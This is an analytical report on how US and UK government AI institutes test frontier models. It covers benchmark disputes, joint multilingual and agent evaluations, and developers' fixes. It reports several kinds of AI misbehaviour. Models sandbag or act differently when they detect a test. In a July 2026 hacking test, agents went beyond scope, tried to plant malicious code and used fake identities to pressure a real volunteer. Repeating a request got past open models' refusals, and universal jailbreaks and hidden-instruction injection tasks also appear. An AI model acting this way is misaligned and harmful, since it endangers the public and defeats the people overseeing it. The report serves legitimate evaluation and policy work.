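DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models released about two months earlier. The US center found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement, as six of the center's nine benchmarks show:

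| Test | Source of the questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Published | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Published | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Published | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | Non-public, built by the US center | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | Non-public | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Assembled by the US center from existing challenges | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |

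V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the published tests but did clearly worse on the others. One possible reason is that models "overfit" to widely available tests, as Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop. Another is that the remaining tests measure skills in which V4 Pro is weaker. The two software tests, for example, involve different kinds of work.

To turn many scores into one measure of capability, the US center borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model completes the task is:

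p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a higher chance when its ability is greater. The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

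The eight-month figure depends on which subjects the center included and how it weighted them. Hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics each counted for a fifth. V4 Pro was close to the American models in science and mathematics, so giving those subjects more weight would make the lag look shorter.

The US center has a mandate to promote American dominance in standards, so readers might suspect it of choosing tests that favoured American companies. It tried to guard against this by committing to its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also published a finding in DeepSeek's favour. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, with differences across the seven ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The center's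 2025 evaluation, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well as performance and security. The main thing the center kept private in 2026 was the content of PortBench.

#### How far open models trail on hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. UK AISI treated the range results as weaker evidence because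 it had fewer ranges than short tasks.

The open models' safeguards barely slowed the testers down. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

This estimate gives security teams a rough idea of how long they have before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the leading models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as open models can with a lag of 4 months, and 2.8 times as long with a lag of 7 months. The estimate compares open models with closed ones released up to February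 2026. UK AISI did not predict how soon open models would match the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Estimating the lag required results from several companies' models on the same private tasks, which a developer would struggle to obtain. However, UK AISI has not published its 2025 lag measurements, so outsiders can see the evidence for a lag of 4 to 7 months but not the evidence for its claim that the lag has shortened.

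### Why the scores are hard to interpret

#### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. For the 2025 trends report, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below one's ability. An automated monitor checked the models' answers and written reasoning and found no reasoning about deliberately underperforming, but in a few cases models detected the evaluation and acted differently.

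That was reassuring but far from conclusive. The institute had confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to, and it accepted that its monitor might miss some cases. The monitor also works only if models write down their reasoning, and UK AISI expected more capable models might do harder tasks while writing down less of it.

A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. It may behave better than it would in ordinary use because it believes someone is watching, or do things it would otherwise avoid because it believes nothing around it is real. Running more of the same tests will not remove either error, and the developer's own testers face the same problem.

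#### Tests that stop being useful

The first models to beat the Zero Energy test completed it every time, so it cannot measure how much better the next model is. UK AISI stressed that the result was a minimum, and that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve it.

Scores also depend on elicitation. When UK AISI spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing that a basic one needed. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached its budget limit. An institute therefore has to keep building harder tests and also make time for elicitation.

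#### Results that do not match

The two estimates for V4 Pro show how difficult comparison is. The US center found a lag of eight months, while UK AISI estimated five months using short hacking tasks. Both may be right, since the US estimate covers five subjects and the UK estimate covers only hacking.

The institutes' procedures differed too, even though the US center ran its agent tests with Inspect, UK AISI's own software. The center allowed up to 1 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) for its hacking tasks, and it counted some kinds of token more heavily than others. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much these choices contributed to the gap.

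OpenAI and Anthropic both objected that UK AISI and the US center do not share standard methods, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* (January 2026). Both companies have an interest in fewer and more predictable tests, but the V4 Pro figures suggest that their complaint has merit.

How large an improvement looks can also depend on the type of test. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in no runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports a smaller difference between the same two models. On Irregular's challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, Elite.

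Simple arithmetic can explain part of this contrast. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets one try at each. Raising its success rate per step from 90% to 98% would raise its chance of completing the whole attack from about 3% to about 52%. Real models can retry failed steps, which makes the effect less extreme, but a modest gain in reliability can still look like a sudden new ability on a long test. The jump still matters to a company under attack, because its main concern is whether the whole attack succeeds.

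### The July 2026 incident

Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system used for a hacking test. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that some of the AI agents in the test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

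The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but in several cases only human caution had prevented it.

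Agents misbehaved in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) and in one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed open internet access, because a human attacker would have it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve by permitted means. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake does not explain every case.

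UK AISI reported mixed evidence on whether the agents thought their targets were real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Mythos at first ruled out one approach because it would cause real harm. It then went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation, concluded that the consequences were "genuine", and carried on.

The government learned something from the incident that developers had not published. UK AISI had never before seen an agent try to deceive real people in this way without being told to. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, Anthropic thanked the institute for its leadership, and OpenAI said testing standards needed to develop along with the models. But UK AISI had not planned to test for this behaviour, and members of the public bore the risk.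 Obsolete praised the institute for disclosing the incident but questioned why it had run the test without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. UK AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider its policy on internet access as models improved.

#### What safe testing costs

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. By then it had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Several of its teams had worked on these changes with help from the NCSC, which left the teams less time to evaluate models. Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least four models in September, during the pause, although UK AISI lacked early access to at least one of them regardless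 of the pause.

Safety precautions can also make a test less realistic. UK AISI had allowed internet access in July to imitate a real attacker. It ran Zero Energy offline, which protected outsiders but deprived the models of a resource that criminals would have. The institute has to accept either some risk to the public or some chance of underestimating what a model can do.

Outside testers now also have to meet developers' conditions. Anthropic paused external hacking tests after its models broke into real systems because of errors in another tester's setup. It resumed them on 31 August with new conditions, Dey reported for Reuters in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Organisations testing models with reduced cyber safeguards must keep them in isolated systems with no internet access by default, check the security of those systems beforehand, and monitor the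 models throughout.

These requirements favour institutes with large budgets. A small institute can still download an open-weight model and test it on a set of questions. But letting a model with reduced safeguards attack a realistic computer network for 15 hours at a time requires secure systems and specialist staff that most members of the Network would struggle to afford.

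## What developers changed after government tests

Some responses to a government's test results demand much more of a developer than others. Fixing a flaw mostly takes engineers' time. Delaying or restricting a release reduces sales and gives competitors an opening. Changing a policy, meaning a standing rule about how the company tests, secures or releases its models, also commits it for models it has not built yet. The evidence that government tests lead to fixes is much stronger than the evidence that they affect releases or policies.

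### Flaws fixed

The fullest accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each described on 12 September 2025 how the US center and UK AISI had been testing their products.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and operates software for its user. The US center found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, they would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. The center's staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but they later built a complete attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The center had studied the product before its release and then attacked the released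 version, so customers were probably exposed until the fix.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May to August 2025, the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led OpenAI to change its software, how it enforced its rules, and how it trained its filters. UK AISI judged that the full system became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned their account.

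Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers, automated filters that detect attempts to misuse a model. Both government bodies tested several versions before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they continued afterwards. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards to remove the whole class of weakness, a bigger change than a patch because it should also stop attacks that nobody has reported.

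Government statements add little independent confirmation. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and an announcement by NIST both refer readers to the two companies' accounts for details.

#### Fixes in 2026

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, record further changes. In April 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The test clearly led to a change. According to OpenAI, the company then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI was wrongly configured, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the same problem from UK AISI's side. Other outside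 testers did confirm that later versions of the safeguards resisted known jailbreaks better.

The next model went through several rounds of testing and repair. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and that these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By the launch in July 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

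Fixes can last from one model to the next. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier testing on it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no material regressions, and the previously reported hacking jailbreaks produced no successful attack on the benchmark. OpenAI also found some new jailbreaks during this testing and took measures against them.

### Releases delayed or restricted

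Government testing seems to have affected the release date of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners. The US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The US center then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

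None of this shows that a test had found something alarming. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. They had already seen a preview of what it could do and made their request before the additional testing. The tests therefore seem to have affected when the restriction ended more than whether it was imposed.

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed even that, denying that the government had given OpenAI any clearance and saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. OpenAI also described its restriction as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to the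 restriction, because earlier that month the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the government barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

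A private company's test prompted this restriction, and the government enforced it using its power over exports. The US center later tested the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same software weaknesses that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a model from the whole market over a minor bypass, and quicker technical advice might have prevented that. An institute's tests may therefore be as useful for preventing needless restrictions as for justifying necessary ones. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

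The companies attribute other delays to their own judgement. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed*. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay a proactive step and not a response to a particular risk.

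### Policies changed

Anthropic made its clearest policy commitments to the government in June 2026, as the export controls on its models ended. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work alongside the testers, give them computing power, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. The commitments followed ten weeks of work with the government on a new approach to AI security. Anthropic did not attribute them to any test result.

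The 2025 account is weaker evidence of influence on policy. Anthropic praised the two government bodies for questioning its assumptions about evidence, monitoring and rapid response, but it did not name any rule it changed as a result.

Accidents seem to have led developers to change more than government tests did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then introduced strict controls on training and testing. When it realised that GPT-6 Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking, it added encryption, monitored every use of the model with tools, and required a test of the model's behaviour before internal use. These rules cover far more of the company's work than the fixes in its 2025 account. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed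 between July and September. Google disclosed its incident only after a newspaper asked about it.

### The terms of access

US testing relies on agreements that the companies chose to sign. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with UK AISI on feedback about possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements are not legally binding.

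The US center, CAISI, later renegotiated both agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. They were still in force in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In its announcement, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with reduced safeguards, and that some of the models were still unreleased. The agreements are meant to encourage voluntary product improvements and allow testing in classified settings.

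The number of evaluations does not show how many led a developer to change anything, and in June this became harder to find out. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials told the center to take down the announcement of the May agreements and to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new executive order. OpenAI was meanwhile calling for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. This suggests the company found some value in the tests, although it may also have preferred a civilian tester to the security agencies that were gaining influence.

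### Whether the tests caused the changes

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own conduct. They choose which findings to publish, and fixing a flaw in a day is good publicity. OpenAI said in 2025 that such work increases trust in its systems and adoption of AI. But its 2026 system cards also include less flattering results, such as UK AISI's failure to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 and the repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. A company that wanted only praise would have omitted those results, so the reported fixes are probably real.

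It is harder to tell whether the companies would have made the same changes without a government test. The speed of OpenAI's response doesn't settle this, because the company also responds quickly to private testers. When the security company Zenity reported a different flaw in OpenAI's agents, OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and fixed the flaw within days, according to SecurityWeek. Large software companies fix serious flaws when someone reports them. A government test makes a difference if it finds something that the company and its other testers would have missed or found much later.

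The GPT-5.6 tests suggest that UK AISI finds flaws that other testers miss. Four private organisations attacked the same safeguards for more than a month and could see about as much of how they worked as UK AISI could. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything they reported. OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a specialised AI chip. The strongest attack from those searches succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after repairs. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, though some rounds may have come before OpenAI had dealt with the other testers' findings, so the comparison is not perfect.

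OpenAI gives its own testing much of the credit for the model's improvement. In a later post, it attributed stronger protection in GPT-5.6 partly to new detectors and partly to better coverage of jailbreaks from its automated searches. Other causes may also have contributed.

Companies could make the government's contribution easier to measure by publishing how much different testers' findings overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that UK AISI reports 12 flaws in a model and the company's other testers independently find three of them. Without UK AISI, the company would probably have missed the other nine before launch. If the other testers had found 11 of the 12, UK AISI's staff could have spent their time better elsewhere.

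#### Whether access should be voluntary

Developers give access voluntarily and can end it. ITPro reported that Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The risk of losing access might also make testers more cautious about publishing results that embarrass a company, though nothing in these accounts shows that this has happened.

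The best argument for voluntary terms is that they bring earlier and deeper access than a legal duty would. A law can make a company hand over a model much more easily than it can make engineers help outsiders get past its safeguards. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of its monitoring systems. It also built special versions for particular tests. Anthropic supplied details of known weaknesses and let testers see how its classifiers scored each attempt. At critical times, its staff were in daily contact with the testers.

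This access makes some results harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI found certain failures using information and privileges that criminals would not have, so criminals might take longer to find the same failures.

The law could also require a basic test before release, and developers could still volunteer more. Amodei, whose company has given government testers some of this deeper access, called in 2026 for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He, at least, does not seem to think a legal duty would ruin this cooperation.

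### State laws and the White House Accord

Besides government tests, developers face pressure from legislation. The first US access agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). The companies may have volunteered partly to show that a law was unnecessary. California's governor vetoed that bill, but a narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new frontier model.

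SB 53 may be one reason OpenAI's 2026 system cards discuss UK AISI's tests. It cannot explain the 2025 fixes or the two companies' accounts of them, because the companies published those accounts before California adopted the law. The law also does not require developers to fix what evaluators find. New York's similar RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it could have influenced the 2026 changes only if companies were preparing early.

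The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, will make it harder to trace the causes of later changes. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX have joined it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
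- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. It came after all the fixes described above, so it did not cause them. From 2027, however, a company may hear about the same weakness from its auditor, its own staff and a government institute, and outsiders will have trouble telling which one persuaded the company to act.

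Auditors could also take over some of the institutes' work by checking companies' safeguards throughout the year, which would leave institutes more time for tests that need secret expertise. But each company hires its own auditor and may prefer a lenient one. The Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Without a common method, one company's clean audit may mean much less than another's. Institutes are well placed to help develop a common method because they have tested several companies' models. Foreign governments would also find the audits more useful if their own institutes had helped write the method.

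Little time remains to do this before the first audits. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Their deadline for minimum standards on the controls those auditors will check is a month later, 31 January 2027.

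## What the joint testing exercises measured

The Network has run three joint exercises to work on common methods and study how to make different governments' test results comparable. These exercises are the best technical evidence on what institutes gain by testing together.

### Three institutes test one model

The pilot ran in October and November 2024, just before the Network's first meeting. In effect, it tested whether teams in different countries would get the same score from the same model on the same public tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. They were studying the testing process, and knew that the tests were too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

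One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The teams then shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way the software picked out the final number. Once they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

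If a model correctly works out that the answer to a question is 42, the software still records a mistake when the length limit cuts the model off before it writes the last line, or when the model writes "42 dollars" and the software expects only "42". On a test of 1,000 questions, Singapore's first score would correspond to 101 mistakes and its corrected score to 38, so the testers' settings caused 63 of the 101 apparent mistakes. Anyone comparing Singapore's first score with the American one would have thought that they came from two different models, one of which made nearly three times as many errors as the other.

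After the teams compared procedures, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6, as one would expect from the case for convening. The work took only three teams and a few weeks.

The second test, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about a passage of text, including some that the passage does not answer. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore gave it basic instructions and four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The scores differed because the teams put different amounts of effort into elicitation, not because any team made a mistake. Agreeing on a procedure would therefore also have meant agreeing on how much effort to make. If the Network chose the least demanding procedure, its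 members would all get the same score, but that score would understate what the model can do.

The American team also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had supplied examples of reasoning only in English. Members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, followed up on that suggestion. It examined whether safeguards hold outside English and whether a judge model can grade the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent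 crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts. Each institute then graded the models' answers in its own languages.

The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but the gap was never more than about 10 to 15%. They were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Surprisingly, the models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

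The judge model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, the rate was 5% or less. The judge's most common error was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the amount of detail seemed to encourage the user. In Japanese, the judge's disagreement rate was larger than the safety gap the exercise was meant to measure, so the judge's grades alone could have been badly misleading. Japanese has plenty of training data, so poor grading is not confined to languages that developers neglect.

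Most of these results come from a single run in each language, and few people checked each grader's work. The graders sometimes judged the same prompt differently when they saw it again.

Britain led a smaller part of the exercise, on hacking. It gave Mistral Large 13,000 prompts from a French test, ten times each, and also ran 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for this part. It reports that members applied lessons from the pilot by agreeing on the prompts beforehand and all using UK AISI's Inspect software, which made the review afterwards faster.

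### Agents that might leak data or commit fraud

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest. It tested AI agents, so the institutes had to judge what a model did over many steps as well as what it wrote. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking.

By the count in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore's part used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools across nine languages. The tools imitated services such as email and banking, so the agents could do no real damage. There were three kinds of task:

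- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.
- The user asks for something harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contains a password.

An agent passed the first kind by refusing, the second by not carrying out the hidden instruction, and the third by finishing the job safely or asking for clarification. It failed if it refused a harmless request or was not competent enough to carry it out.

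In English, the two agents passed about 40% of tasks between them. Across languages, Model A passed 33% to 57% of tasks, averaging 46%, and Model B passed 14% to 35%, averaging 23%. The chatbots in the second exercise had much higher pass rates. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, but caution that the two exercises used different models and tasks.

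Agents sometimes failed tasks because they could not carry them out, so a 40% pass rate does not mean that they did harm in the other 60%. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for this reason. More worryingly, the Canadian team, which analysed the results in Farsi, found that inability made some agents look safer. Agents that began a harmful task often completed it in English but only partly in Farsi, because they could not work the translated tools. Model B also resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadians suspected that it was just worse at following them. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as the agents' capabilities improved.

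The French team concluded that one overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret. An average would hide that Model A passed fewer of the ordinary harmless tasks in French than in English (52% versus 72%), but more of the privacy tasks with a hidden instruction (92% versus 84%).

Small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference. Each agent attempted 156 tasks once in each language, so a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Hindi trailed English by only three points overall. Even Model A's English score differs between analyses, at 57.1% in the Canadian one and 60% in the French one, possibly because the teams handled unclassifiable runs differently.

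The agents sometimes noticed that the setting was artificial. In English, this happened at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. One agent invented an identity and filled in an application for a US social security number, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". More realistic tools might reduce this problem, although in some cases nothing about the tools explained the agent's suspicion.

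#### How well models judge other models

Two judge models graded the agents' work, and human graders checked it. The organisers put the judges' grades on a separate sheet to reduce their influence on the human graders. Participants had asked for this change after the second exercise. Model C disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases on average, and Model D in about 28%. Model D's disagreement rate reached 41% in the worst language.

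The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another, a judge recognised that the agent had started the task but still recorded an outright refusal. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans, so testers cannot correct for leniency by subtracting the same number of points from every score.

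The rate of disagreement between a judge model and human graders also does not show how wrong the final score will be. Suppose humans pass 40 of 100 runs and the judge disagrees with them about 20. If the judge wrongly passes all 20, the score will be 60%. If it wrongly passes ten and wrongly fails ten, the score will be 40%, which matches the human score even though a fifth of the judge's grades are wrong. Institutes that want to use judge models therefore need people to check a sample of individual grades in every language, not just compare the totals.

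### Which settings change a hacking score

The British-led part used two open-weight models, E and F, and two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran the same baseline tests, then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | From 0.55 to 1.15 | High values hurt one model and barely affected the other |
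| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Token limit per attempt | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Instructions | Two ways of prompting the model to reason | No significant effect |
| Tools | Removing one of two ways to run commands | No significant effect |

The choice of challenges mattered more than any of these settings. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded about 68% of the time on Intercode and 10% on Cybench.

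The official accounts contradict each other about which model got worse at high temperatures. UK AISI's summary and the recommendations at the end of the full report both name Model F, but the statistical analysis by Seah and colleagues shows that it was Model E, so somebody probably swapped the labels. On Intercode, Model E used more than twice as many distinct commands at the highest temperature as at the lowest, but its average score was 39% lower.

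An agent that runs out of tokens may not benefit from having more, so testers need to read records of what it did. Model E ran out in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it hardly did any better with twice as many tokens because it tended to repeat a plan that had already failed. Model F more often gave up early. Stronger models can make better use of extra tokens, as Claude Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. Institutes will therefore have to remeasure the right limit as models improve and regularly update any common method they agree on.

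Removing a tool had little effect because the agents found ways around it, such as running one kind of command from inside another. These workarounds took much more text. On Intercode, removing the tool for running Python programs increased token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The finding of "no significant effect" is also weak because the margins of error were wide and the teams tried only two changes to the instructions and two to the tools.

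A model's score can depend heavily on how institutes count attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others. A tester who gives credit for any success in ten attempts would report a much higher score than one who averages all ten.

#### Faults in the tests themselves

A search for error messages found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task's instructions referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts.

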